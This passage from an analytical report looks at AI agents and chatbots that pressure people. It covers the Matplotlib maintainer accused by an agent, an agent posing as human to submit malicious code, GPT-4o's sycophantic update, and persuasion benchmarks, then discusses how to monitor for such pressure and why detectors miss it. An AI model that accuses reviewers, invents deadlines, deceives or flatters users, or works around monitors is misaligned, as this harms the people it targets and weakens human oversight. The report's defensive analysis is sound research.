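No one measured how carefully the reviewer checked in either case. Shambaugh closed the change before the attack, so the attack could not have affected that decision. But he spent hours that day on a public reply, time he could have spent as a volunteer reviewing other code. The attack may also have made him more determined to refuse, through reactance, though he had no reason to reconsider anyway. The other maintainer also refused, so the checking was good enough that time, but the endorsements may still have made it less thorough.

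Researchers could test whether urgent or hostile AI messages affect human scrutiny by asking experienced reviewers to examine code with known faults and randomly attaching a polite, urgent or accusing message to each piece.

### What helped the reviewers

Because Matplotlib had a clear rule, Shambaugh did not have to prove that the agent's code was bad, and another maintainer could have given the same answer. But such a rule works only if the reviewer can recognise an agent, so it would not have stopped Mythos 5, which was posing as human. There, people had to find the fault in the code itself.

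Shambaugh was also unusually well prepared. He had experimented with AI agents, knew how OpenClaw worked and had already removed much of his personal information from the internet. On The Shamblog he warned that "the next thousand people" would not be ready. The maintainer in the AISI incident had help from a member of the public, who suspected the code and opened it in an isolated environment where it could do no damage. AISI credits human judgement and ordinary security practice with preventing the worst outcomes, but notes that in several cases they did so only narrowly.

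Neither maintainer had a deadline, and their projects lost little while the code waited. Reviewers can lose that freedom, though. Collin could take as long as he liked over each change to XZ until other people began to treat his slowness as the problem. Freedom to delay probably protects reviewers better when colleagues share the work and defend the delay, but Collin had few colleagues apart from Jia Tan.

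## Provocation in threat models of AI manipulation

An accusing message like the one Shambaugh faced could come from an agent trying to finish a task, from a person who told an agent to attack, or from a model poorly trained in how to address people. The source matters for preventing another attack because the remedies differ. A threat model distinguishes these cases by stating who acts, for what purpose, by what means, against whom and with what harm. The table does this for four possible sources of provocation and pressure.

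| Source | Who acts, and why | Likely means | Likely targets | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on user approval | A developer rewards replies that users like, without intending the result | Taking the user's side, feeding anger at others | Any user | Rash decisions, broken relationships |
| Product design | A company earns more when users stay | Guilt, complaints about leaving | Attached or dependent users | Lost time and money |
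| Operator or criminal | A person wants money, access or influence | Whatever the model will write | People the operator selects | Fraud, stolen accounts |
| Model pursuing a goal | An agent tries to complete its task | Accusations, invented support | Reviewers and others in its way | Approval of unsafe work |

### Training on user approval

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this sycophancy included flattery but also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". OpenAI completed the release on a Friday, changed the model's system prompt on Sunday night and began withdrawing the update on Monday. About 500 million people then used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

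OpenAI explains that it trains its models with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals measure qualities such as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

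An example with invented numbers shows how a change in weighting can have this effect. Suppose a user is furious with a colleague. A reply that advises waiting a day scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.3 on user feedback. A reply that joins in the anger scores 0.5 and 0.9. If feedback has weight *w* and the primary signal has weight 1 − *w*, the total scores are 0.8 − 0.5*w* for the cautious reply and 0.5 + 0.4*w* for the angry one. The cautious reply scores higher as long as *w* is below one third. Above that, training favours the angry reply, even though nobody intended it to.

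Few users would give a thumbs-up to an insult, so training a model on user approval should make it less likely to quarrel with users the way Bing Chat did. But it could easily make the model more likely to join users' quarrels with other people. Approval training therefore explains anger at a third party better than it explains hostility towards the user.

The tests before release missed the problem partly because they measured much the same thing as the new reward, which was whether users were pleased, and a model that has learned to please people will tend to do well on such tests. OpenAI had given the update to a small number of users and recorded their thumbs ratings, preferences and usage. Those users liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway, which it later called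 "the wrong call".

OpenAI's account is limited evidence about human scrutiny. The company's early assessment was that several changes may each have contributed to the model's behaviour. OpenAI gives no figures for how often the model fuelled anger and does not report whether anyone acted on its advice. The account does show that a major developer accidentally released a model that encouraged anger and haste.

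### Product design

Thumbs ratings let users penalize a reply they dislike, but session length counts someone who stays to argue the same as someone who stays for pleasure. When companion apps answered a farewell with guilt or a refusal, these coercive replies kept people in the chat but made them more inclined to quit the app. A company that trained or selected its chatbot on session length alone could end up with such replies without having written them.

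Designers also decide how easily a user can leave. Suppose an airline makes a chatbot the only way to claim a refund. Few passengers would end the conversation over a rude or threatening reply, because they need the chatbot to get their money back. The same reply from an optional shopping assistant would drive customers away. An assessment of the model alone would miss this difference, since the risk comes from where the company deploys it.

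It is unknown whether the companies behind the companion apps intended such replies. Intent matters less for a threat model than it would in court, because a company can change the design either way.

### Operators and criminals

An operator who wants a model to pressure people can ask it to, but the model may refuse. *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models refuse such requests. Its framework, PersuSafety, contains 472 unethical persuasion tasks, such as selling a retirement plan with inflated returns, and 100 ethically neutral ones. OpenAI's o1 model drafted the tasks, and people removed the implausible ones. One language model played the persuader and another, usually GPT-4o, played the target, for up to 15 turns.

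The eight persuader models, from 2023 and 2024, varied widely in how often they refused the unethical tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of them, while Mistral-7B, a small downloadable model, accepted most. Downloadable models were generally more willing than the others, although Qwen2.5-7B refused more often than GPT-4o.

Liu and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to score each model's use of 15 unethical tactics in the tasks that the model accepted. These tactics include guilt-tripping, fear-mongering, pressure and coercion, and "false scarcity", which covers false urgency. Each tactic scored 0 if it was absent, 1 if its use was ambiguous and 2 if its use was clear. Human checkers agreed with 92.6% of Claude's judgements. Most models relied mainly on false information and manipulative emotional appeals.

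Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the most tasks, but used unethical tactics heavily in those it accepted. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to refuse harmful tasks does not predict how it behaves once it has accepted one. That seems right, but ranking the models by their use of these tactics would be unreliable, because each model's score covers only the tasks it accepted. A model that refused most tasks was judged on a small set that was probably less blatantly harmful.

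The instructions also affect what the scores mean, because the prompt defined a list of strategies, described the target's personality and told the persuader to choose strategies that fitted the target's weaknesses. When the persuader knew about those weaknesses, Claude's average score for guilt-tripping on neutral tasks rose from 0.70 to 1.28. A criminal might well write such a prompt, so the test is a fair guide to what a criminal could get from a model, but a poor guide to what a model would do if nobody suggested any tactics.

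PersuSafety cannot show whether pressure works. The researchers told the simulated targets how to be vulnerable, instructing the "anxious" one, for example, to be receptive to urgent offers. Claude also rated how effective each conversation was, on a scale whose lowest level mentions "inappropriate pressure tactics" as a possible feature of a failed attempt. A conversation could therefore get a low rating partly because it contained crude pressure. Akbulut and colleagues object to benchmarks of this kind more generally, arguing that manipulation succeeds only if a person actually changes their mind.

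Refusals offer limited protection, because a determined criminal will look for a model that complies. Google's safety framework warns that anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, may be able to remove its safeguards. Refusals are probably more effective at stopping careless marketing by companies than organised fraud.

### A model pursuing a goal

PersuSafety also tested a situation closer to that of an agent that resorts to pressure to finish its work. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o neutral tasks and added either a benefit for succeeding or "situational pressure", such as a time limit or a penalty for failure. The table gives the average score for unethical tactics against four types of target, on the same scale of 0 to 2.

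| Condition | Emotionally sensitive | Conflict-averse | Gullible | Anxious | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added constraint | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Benefit from succeeding | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Situational pressure | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

Under situational pressure, the model seems to have passed some of that pressure on to its target, but the increase is small, and more than half of it comes from conversations with the conflict-averse target. The researchers call the increase significant but report no statistical test for it. A benefit from succeeding made almost no difference.

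The matplotlib and AI Security Institute cases are better evidence because the agents put pressure on real people. In both cases, a person had set the agent's task, and neither shows a model using hostility for a purpose of its own. Whether a model is hostile in pursuit of an assigned task or for its own purpose would matter a great deal for predicting what it might do next, but very little to a maintainer deciding whether to accept its code.

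In DeepMind's experiments, the model also used manipulative cues when it had a covert goal but no instruction to use them. Ordinary instructions to sell, recruit or win approval could have a similar effect, so an operator who asks only for results may also get a model that pressures people. This makes it hard to tell whether a manipulative tactic came from the operator or the model.

### When hostility would pay

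The formula S = e(1 − cd) shows how much hostility would have to weaken checking to make up for the people it drives away, whoever is behind the message. All the values of e, c and d in this part are invented.

Suppose that 80% of people would engage with a calm message and comply if nothing seemed wrong, 60% of them check it, and a check works 70% of the time:

S = 0.8 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.8 × 0.58 ≈ 0.46

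Now suppose that a hostile version halves both engagement and checking:

S = 0.4 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.4 × 0.79 ≈ 0.32

The hostile message does worse even though it halves checking. To match the calm one, it would need

e = 0.464 / 0.79 ≈ 0.59

so it could afford to lose only about a quarter of the people who would have engaged. With e at 0.4, it would still fall short if it stopped people from checking altogether, because S cannot be higher than e.

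The result changes when the target cannot leave. If e stays at 0.8 while c falls to 0.3, S rises to 0.63. But keeping the target there doesn't help the attacker if hostility makes that person suspicious enough to raise c to 0.8, because S then drops to 0.35, below the figure for the calm message.

A careful reviewer is a more worrying case. Suppose the reviewer checks 95% of the time and checks work 90% of the time. The calm message then succeeds only about 12% of the time. If hostility halved both e and c, it would succeed about 23% of the time, and the break-even value of e would be only 0.20. None of the experiments shows that hostility can halve a careful reviewer's checking, and reactance gives some reason to expect the opposite. But a much smaller effect would matter here than with an ordinary user.

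Anger at a third party could also keep e high, because it gives the user no reason to leave the chatbot. But this anger has a small average effect on attitudes, so the attacker would mostly benefit by keeping users from leaving.

Hostility also hurts an attacker's chances less when the attacker needs just one hasty act. Suppose a slow fraud requires the target to stay through five messages. If 80% of targets stay after each message, 33% are still there at the end, but if 40% stay each time, only 1% are. A criminal who needs a single password risks driving the target away only once, and does not care whether the victim is furious an hour later.

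A method that rarely works can still be worthwhile if it is used on enough people. If one message in 10,000 succeeds, a million messages will produce 100 victims. Calm messages would benefit just as much from volume, but a criminal could send hostile ones to people who had ignored the calm ones. Harm from accidental hostility can also add up. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in 2025. If one in a million had given way to an angry or urgent reply and made a bad decision, that would have been 500 people a week. Akbulut and colleagues note that low-level harm to individuals may amount to large-scale harm to society.

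### Developers' safety frameworks

Developers of the most capable models publish safety frameworks, which state what dangerous abilities they look for and what they will do if they find them. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. The current version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), sets a "critical capability level" for it. A model reaches this level if talking to it can "systematically and substantially" change what people believe and do in certain high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe additional harm. Google DeepMind describes the threshold as exploratory.

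A brief outburst, even a successful one, would not meet that test unless it were part of something systematic and the total harm were severe. The threshold also concerns what a model can do, so a model that often insulted people to no effect would be further from it than a polite and highly persuasive one. The 2026 version introduced a lower tier of "tracked" levels for significant but less than severe risks, but so far this tier covers only weapons of mass destruction and AI research and misalignment, not manipulation.

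Google DeepMind also classes manipulation as misuse, in which a person uses the model to cause harm. An agent that pressures a reviewer on its own initiative would fall under misalignment, where the relevant level depends partly on "stealth", the ability to get around basic oversight. An agent that publicly accuses a maintainer is trying to get around oversight, but it is doing so openly. It could therefore have too little effect on the public to reach the manipulation threshold and still not fit comfortably under stealth.

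The framework justifies moderate security for manipulative models partly on the grounds that the harm has "lower velocity" and that society can defend against it. This is plausible for a campaign to change public opinion, but less so for a message that gets someone to approve a payment within minutes. The newsletter writer frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new tier but objects that the framework relies on Google's internal judgement and has little external accountability. That judgement matters a lot because the threshold is so loosely worded.

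Akbulut and colleagues note that three other developers, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, have mentioned manipulation or related ideas in model cards, which describe a model and its tests, or in published rules for its behaviour. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's personality, reliability or deception as reasons to block a launch, even if the problems are hard to measure and user tests look good. The promise sets no minimum scale of harm, so it could cover brief provocation, but it leaves OpenAI to decide how much provocation is too much.

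### The EU code of practice

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, reproduced on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to the most capable models. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who sign up must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control and weapons of mass destruction.

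The code defines harmful manipulation as the risk that a model enables "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" across large populations or among people who make high-stakes decisions. It mentions "in particular" multi-turn conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect. An insult is easy to detect, but "in particular" means the definition could also cover open pressure. The word "strategic" is a bigger obstacle to counting accidental provocation as harmful manipulation, since a model that becomes hostile because of a quirk in training has no strategy.

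The reference to high-stakes decision-makers could matter for reviewers. A person who approves software for millions of computers, or payments for a large company, is arguably one, though the code's glossary does not define the term. If so, pressure on one person could count even without a campaign aimed at the public. The risk would still have to be systemic, which means, among other things, that its effects can spread at scale. The effects of malicious code in a widely used library could spread that way.

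The code also lists a model's tendency to manipulate or deceive as a possible source of risk, separate from its ability to do so. Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold does not include this tendency. Under the code, a developer that kept finding unprompted threats in its model's replies would have a reason to investigate, even if the threats had not yet worked on anyone.

Signatories have to turn these general terms into tests. The research organisation METR has drafted a template for signatories, the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). It copies the code's first sentence on harmful manipulation but omits the one about long conversations and influence that is hard to detect. A developer that adopted the shorter wording would have less reason to ignore an openly hostile message.

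The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) considers the code's treatment of manipulation too vague, especially on elections and civic participation. The signatories have since discussed the details with the European Commission. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that their taskforce considered how to identify scenarios of harmful manipulation. At a later meeting, they discussed supplementing pre-release tests with information about models' real-world behaviour, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Such information would be especially useful for detecting provocation that appears only after many turns or with certain users.

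### Article 5 of the AI Act

The code asks developers to manage a risk, whereas Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits certain practices outright. The main provision on manipulation, quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, covers AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". These techniques must materially distort people's behaviour, either as their objective "or the effect" they have. Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that the ban also requires significant harm to be reasonably likely. A companion provision covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

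Open hostility can in principle qualify as manipulation under the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, because Recital 29, part of the explanatory text before the articles, includes techniques that people notice but "are not able to control or resist". The Act also sets no minimum length for an interaction, so a single message that frightened someone into emptying a savings account could qualify. The Bing quarrel about a film would not, because it was unlikely to cause anyone significant harm.

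Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI requires intent. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reads the Commission's guidelines as covering purposefully manipulative techniques only if the provider or the business using the system intends significant harm. The Act's words "or the effect" support the broader reading, while "purposefully" supports the narrower one. A criminal's chatbot could be banned under either reading, but a model that had learned from user ratings to encourage rash decisions would probably fall outside the ban under the narrower one.

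The Commission's February 2025 guidelines also allow much emotional influence. As DLA Piper (2025) summarises them, lawful persuasion may appeal to emotion as well as reason if it explains the system's objectives and how it works. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists two of the guidelines' examples of systems that fall outside the ban because they are unlikely to cause significant harm. One is a companion app that makes users more engaged without manipulative or deceptive practices, and the other is a system that sends simulated phishing messages to teach people about security. A simulated phishing message may contain the same false deadline as a real one, so the law cannot simply prohibit false deadlines.

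Requiring significant harm makes sense for a ban, because otherwise a sales chatbot could break the law by saying that an offer ends tonight. The requirement is less useful to a developer deciding whether to release a model. Akbulut and colleagues argue that pre-release tests should also cover the process of manipulation, since developers can observe a model's behaviour at that stage but not its eventual effects on users.

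### A separate category or one cue among many

The gaps in these rules are the best argument for making provocation a separate threat category. Frameworks that look for large changes in belief may miss people who act in haste while still doubting the message, as participants in the Stanford advertising experiment seem to have been inclined to do. Thresholds based on large numbers of victims may miss pressure on a handful of reviewers. Also, neither the 15 tactics in PersuSafety nor the eight cues that DeepMind counted include insulting the user or deliberately making the user angry. The nearest are guilt, coercion and maligning others.

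Treating provocation as a separate category would also encourage different tests. Researchers would have to record whether people who cannot easily leave the interaction checked the AI's output, instead of asking people who can leave whether they changed their minds.

One argument against treating provocation as a special danger is that little evidence supports it. Instructing a model to use more manipulative cues made little difference in DeepMind's public policy experiments, and no experiment has yet shown that hostile AI output reduces checking. Flattery and patient reassurance look more dangerous for most users, since they do not drive people away. If developers treated provocation as a special danger, they might also train models to be courteous and consider the problem solved, even though a courteous model can still invent a deadline.

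Incidents also seldom involve provocation alone. In the AI Security Institute case, the agent's complaint about fairness was a small part of an attack that relied mostly on false identities and malicious code. Dividing such an attack between several categories could make each part look minor. Some urgent or unwelcome messages are also appropriate. A model's warning about a gas leak should be urgent, and its refusal to approve a dangerous change should not have to sound cheerful.

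Provocation seems to belong on the list of manipulative cues, with entries for insults and for anger at third parties added to lists that lack them. But pressure on reviewers deserves its own threat scenario, because reviewers often cannot leave and their checks protect everyone else. Tests of that scenario should record whether reviewers approve faulty code, because a questionnaire about beliefs would miss a reviewer who still suspected the code was faulty but approved it to end the argument.

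## Monitoring deployed conversational agents

Tests before release did not stop OpenAI from shipping a model that encouraged anger and haste, and no test can cover every long conversation that users will have. Developers therefore also need to watch for models pressuring users after release. A monitor is a system or team that examines a deployed model's conversations for harmful behaviour. It can see what the model wrote, but usually not whether the person checked it, because most checking happens outside the chat.

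### From the log to the response

Suppose a bank gives its customers an assistant that can move money. The assistant tells a customer that a savings rate will end in 15 minutes and that she needn't bother her son about it. When she says she would rather wait, it replies that people who wait usually regret it, and she transfers £8,000.

**Logging.** The bank's log should include the text and time of each message, the bank's instructions to the model, the results of any tools the model used, and the transfer itself. If the log shows that the model looked up the savings rate and found that closing time, the deadline was genuine. If nothing in the log mentions a closing time, the model probably made it up. The company that developed the model may see only the chat, in which case it cannot connect the deadline with the £8,000 transfer.

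A monitor can score single messages, whole conversations or a user's conversations over several weeks. Scoring single messages is quick, but no message in the example looks alarming by itself. The pressure becomes clear only when the monitor reads the customer's refusal and the reply together. Scoring single messages also produces more false alarms in long conversations. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, a harmless conversation with 50 model messages has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of at least one flag.

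Weeks of conversations can reveal a slow build-up of trust or dependence that no single conversation shows. After its sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI admitted in a statement quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

**Screening and judging.** Having a large model read everything is expensive, so monitoring often starts with a cheaper filter. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used this design to study 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on several scales from "none" to "severe".

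OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with known harmful ones. Blocklists and hash-matching do little against an invented deadline because the model can word it differently each time. Classifiers used to adapt slowly because a company had to collect examples of each violation and retrain the classifier whenever its policy changed. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI has released classifiers that read a written policy and apply it to new content. The bank could write a rule against unsupported deadlines and start using it the same day, though it would still have to test how well the classifier followed the rule.

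**Human review and response.** A person reads what the judge has flagged and decides what to do. OpenAI's page describes assessing flagged accounts and conversations, with penalties that can include loss of access. Those penalties suit a user who is breaking the rules, but not the bank's customer, who only used the assistant. When the model is at fault, the bank should correct the model's instructions or withdraw the model, and contact the customer while she can still reverse the transfer.

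### Why an abuse filter is a poor substitute

The abusive-language filters that many companies already use would catch some insults if applied to hostile output. They would miss the bank's assistant, which was polite throughout, and probably Bing Chat's "Please don't doubt me". They would also miss a model that warmly takes the user's side against somebody else.

An abuse filter would also flag a lot of harmless text. People ask chatbots to mock their poems, play villains and shout at them like a drill sergeant. Even a model judge with detailed instructions can misread role-play. Sharma and colleagues looked for users who treated Claude as an authority over them, but their judge also flagged conversations in which users had Claude call them "Master". This reversal was the second most common pattern among the 539 conversations they analysed for that measure.

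Other signals are closer to the ways in which pressure might weaken scrutiny:

| Signal | In the bank example | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A deadline with no source | Nothing in the log supports the 15 minutes | The source is real but missing from the log |
| Discouragement of outside advice | The customer needn't bother her son | The question really is too simple to need advice |
| Pressure after a refusal | People who wait usually regret it | The model is repeating a necessary safety warning |
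| Rising intensity | Each message is more alarming than the last | The user's situation is getting worse |
| A costly act soon afterwards | £8,000 leaves the account within minutes | The customer had already decided |

In the formula S = e(1 − cd), an unsupported deadline and discouragement of outside advice mainly risk lowering c, the chance that the person checks. Pressure after a refusal may lower d if the person had found a fault and was trying to act on it, or raise e if they were just unwilling. The costly act shows which conversations to look at first, but it is not a sign of manipulation.

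Existing definitions only partly cover these signals. Akbulut and colleagues define false urgency as pressing someone to decide by emphasising a limited timeframe or creating a sense of scarcity. This definition doesn't require the deadline to be untrue, so a judge that applied it literally would flag a correct reminder about a tax return. However, the judge would not flag telling a customer not to bother her son as sowing doubt about her environment, because it doesn't question anything he might say.

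A monitor could measure rising intensity by scoring each message from 0 to 10 and comparing the first five with the last five. It should average the user's and the model's scores separately, because otherwise an upset user could raise the average while the model stayed calm.

### How well detectors work

The judge in Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments is among the more carefully validated ones. Akbulut and colleagues assembled 499 model turns from 271 conversations and collected 5,401 annotations from crowd-workers, experts and their own team. On clear examples, labelled by outside experts, the judge was right 94.8% of the time. It found 93.8% of the cues (recall), and 92.8% of its flags were correct (precision).

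The judge did much worse on a harder set of responses, which an earlier version of it had flagged and which included no obvious negatives. Its labels matched those of human raters on 57.3% of these, and its precision was 69.9%. This is partly because people disagree about what counts as manipulation. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.15 between experts and the judge and −0.046 between experts and laypeople. Akbulut and colleagues take this difference as a sign that the judge identifies the cues more consistently than laypeople do. But 0.15 is still very low, so it is hard to say what the correct answer is in borderline cases.

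These figures combine all eight cues, and the paper doesn't report accuracy for each one, so the judge could be good at spotting guilt and poor at spotting false urgency. The team also validated the judge only on conversations about public policy, where a deadline to move money would seldom come up.

Pi and colleagues tested intent-aware prompting, in which a language model infers each speaker's goal before judging whether the conversation is manipulative. In their simulated conversations, it raised few if any false alarms but missed 73% of the malicious assistants. They then asked for a score from 0 to 10 instead of a yes or no, and counted any assistant scoring above 2 as manipulative. This cut the misses to 20%. It seems that the model had detected signs of manipulation in many of the assistants it missed, but too weakly to answer yes.

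Detection worked best for financial decisions, perhaps because misleading investment claims are easy to recognise. It worked less well on assistants that had planned their approach, which received lower manipulation scores than those that had not, even though the simulated users accepted their advice more often. A monitor that ranked conversations by score would therefore tend to rank the more effective manipulators lower. There were no false alarms, but a detector that raises none in 300 harmless conversations could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 1%, which is far too high for a service with millions of users.

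Real transcripts are a better test than simulations. Adler ran safety classifiers over parts of Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT. OpenAI had developed these classifiers with MIT and made them public, according to Futurism. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* reports that, in a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique. It also reports that it is unclear whether OpenAI was running such classifiers on ChatGPT at the time.

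Adler's result shows that classifiers OpenAI already had could have drawn attention to the conversation. It does not show how well they would work as a monitor, because Adler applied them to a transcript already known to be harmful. Chatbots often agree with people in ordinary conversations too, so anyone using the classifiers to monitor conversations would need to know how often they flag ones about a student's essay or a holiday plan.

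The study by Sharma and colleagues comes closest to monitoring at full scale. They examined a week of Claude conversations from December 2025 for signs that the model could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They found severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076% of conversations. In the worst cases, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution with phrases such as "SMOKING GUN", often over more than 30 exchanges. In most groups of conversations with potential to distort beliefs, the problem grew as the conversation went on, which supports treating a rise over time as a signal.

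Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of their judge's ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since a judge that always answered "mild" would meet it for every conversation the human had not rated severe. Their lightweight filter also dropped just over 10% of the conversations with a moderate or severe problem before they reached the judge. The study shows that a company can run this kind of pipeline on more than a million conversations, but none of its scales measures hostility or urgency, so it gives no estimate of how often Claude hurried or insulted anyone.

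### The base-rate problem

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose that 1,000 of 1,000,000 conversations are bad, close to the rate that Sharma and colleagues found for severe potential to distort beliefs. A detector with 90% recall flags 900 of them. If it also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless conversations, it adds 9,990 false alarms. Its precision is

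900 / (900 + 9,990) ≈ 8%

so a reviewer would read about eleven harmless conversations for every bad one. At five minutes each, the whole pile would take about 900 hours.

A second detector can reduce the pile. If it keeps 90% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones, 810 bad conversations and about 500 harmless ones remain:

810 / (810 + 500) ≈ 62%

The reading now takes about 110 hours, but the two detectors together miss 190 of the 1,000 bad conversations, compared with 100 for the first detector alone.

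Writing the same calculation in odds form shows why this works. The odds that a conversation is bad start at 1 to 999. Each detector multiplies those odds by its recall divided by its false-alarm rate, which is 0.9/0.01 = 90 for the first and 0.9/0.05 = 18 for the second. The result is about 1.6 to 1, or 62%. The false-alarm rate therefore matters far more than the last few points of recall. Raising the first detector's recall from 90% to 99% would increase the odds by a tenth, while halving its false-alarm rate would double them.

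Current judges may not reach a 1% false-alarm rate. Akbulut and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate, but their accuracy, precision and recall on clear examples imply one of about 4.6%. At that rate, the example would have roughly 46,000 false alarms and a precision of 2%. The comparison is rough because their figures are for single responses, not whole conversations.

The second detector's 5% false-positive rate is also optimistic, because the only harmless conversations it receives are those the first detector wrongly flagged, and these are likely to be the confusing cases. DeepMind's harder test set came about in a similar way, and the judge's performance fell sharply on it. If the second detector kept 30% of the false flags instead of 5%, about 3,000 would remain and precision would drop to 21%.

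Monitors also have to read a random sample of unflagged conversations, because the flagged ones don't show which ones were missed. In the example, the 190 missed conversations are spread among nearly a million others, so a random sample of 5,000 would contain about one.

A monitor can be more precise if it looks where bad conversations are more common, such as in user complaints. If one complaint in ten described a bad conversation, the first detector alone would reach a precision of about 91%. But someone has to read the complaints. According to Adler, when Brooks reported psychological harm to OpenAI and asked for his case to be sent to its safety or legal team, the next reply was a generic message about hallucinations that suggested giving incorrect answers a thumbs-down.

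The subject of a conversation can also help decide which conversations to monitor. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for distortion in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. However, a monitor for pressure on code reviewers could not skip software conversations, because although such pressure would be rare there, a single success could do a lot of damage.

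### Pauses and independent confirmation

A monitor's response should depend on how likely its flags are to be correct. Ending every conversation that the first detector flagged would cut off 9,990 harmless ones. Pausing each for ten seconds would delay users by about 30 hours in total. If pauses work, they are therefore acceptable at a stage where precision is still low.

Antonucci, Levy and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Study to Assess the Impact of Timers on User Susceptibility*, tested how forced pauses affect people's susceptibility to phishing. They recruited 107 people and gave them a phone app with a simulated inbox, which received five emails a day for a week. When someone in a timer group opened an email with a link or attachment, a warning appeared and they had to wait three, five or seven seconds before doing anything. The final data cover 106 participants and 1,796 encounters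 with phishing emails.

Participants clicked in about 88% of encounters without a timer and about 75% with a five-second countdown. A seven-second countdown did no better than no timer. In the comparison of warning-text colours, the lowest rate was about 65%, with grey text and a seven-second wait. The abstract nevertheless recommends a three-second countdown with red text. The best setting changed between comparisons, so some of the differences are probably due to chance. The analysis also treated encounters as independent, although many came from the same people, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

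The study does not show why clicks fell. The timer always came with a warning, so the warning may have caused the drop. The analysis also left out genuine emails. If people clicked less on those too, the timer lowered e, their willingness to engage with any email, without improving their checking. The baseline of 88% also suggests that many participants did not treat the inbox as real.

A pause gives people time to check a message, but it does not teach them how. Before the experiment, Antonucci and colleagues showed sample emails to 42 cybersecurity experts, and a majority recognised only one of the ten phishing emails. The researchers later revised many of the emails. A few more seconds would have done little for people who could not see the fault, and a few seconds is too short for anger or fear to fade. The bank could hold an £8,000 transfer until the next morning, unless the delay would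 be dangerous. It should also stop the assistant from writing during the pause, or the customer may use the time to read more reasons to hurry.

Independent confirmation adds a second check by someone who has not been exposed to the pressure. In the earlier example about urgency, pressure cut a willing customer's chance of checking to 40%, so a bad request succeeded 72% of the time. Suppose a bank employee must also approve the transfer, checks 90% of the time and catches 70% of the bad requests they check. The chance of success falls to 0.72 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.7), or about 27%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a second check can help a great deal even when the first catches few bad requests.

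The calculation assumes that the two checks are independent, but they aren't if the assistant writes the employee's briefing, because the employee will read the same invented deadline. The bank should instead show the employee the payment details and whatever its own systems hold about the savings rate. Confirmation costs money and delays honest customers, so it makes sense only for actions that are expensive or hard to reverse. If employees have to approve hundreds of small payments a day, they will probably start approving them without looking.

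### Protecting the people who review

People who monitor agents can come under the same pressure as users. They read accusations and pleas all day, and an agent that learns it is being reviewed may address the reviewer directly. It might claim that a delay will harm a customer, or accuse the reviewer of bias, as the matplotlib agent accused Scott Shambaugh.

Some protections are simple. The agent should have no way to contact the reviewer or learn who it is. Reviewers should see any deadline next to the evidence for it. If time runs out, the system should hold the action instead of approving it, so that the agent never benefits from delay. A colleague who has not read the agent's messages can review disputed refusals. The case for these measures rests more on reasoning than on experiments, but most of them take little effort.

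Reviewers could also read a neutral summary before the original text. Sharma and colleagues used model-written summaries to study conversations without reading them, but found that summaries of groups of conversations were not always faithful. A summary that left out insults would spare reviewers some stress, but it could also leave out the signs of manipulation they are looking for, so they need access to the original.

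When 92% of alerts are false alarms, reviewers learn to expect them and may dismiss a true one in seconds. Better precision therefore improves the quality of human review as well as saving time.

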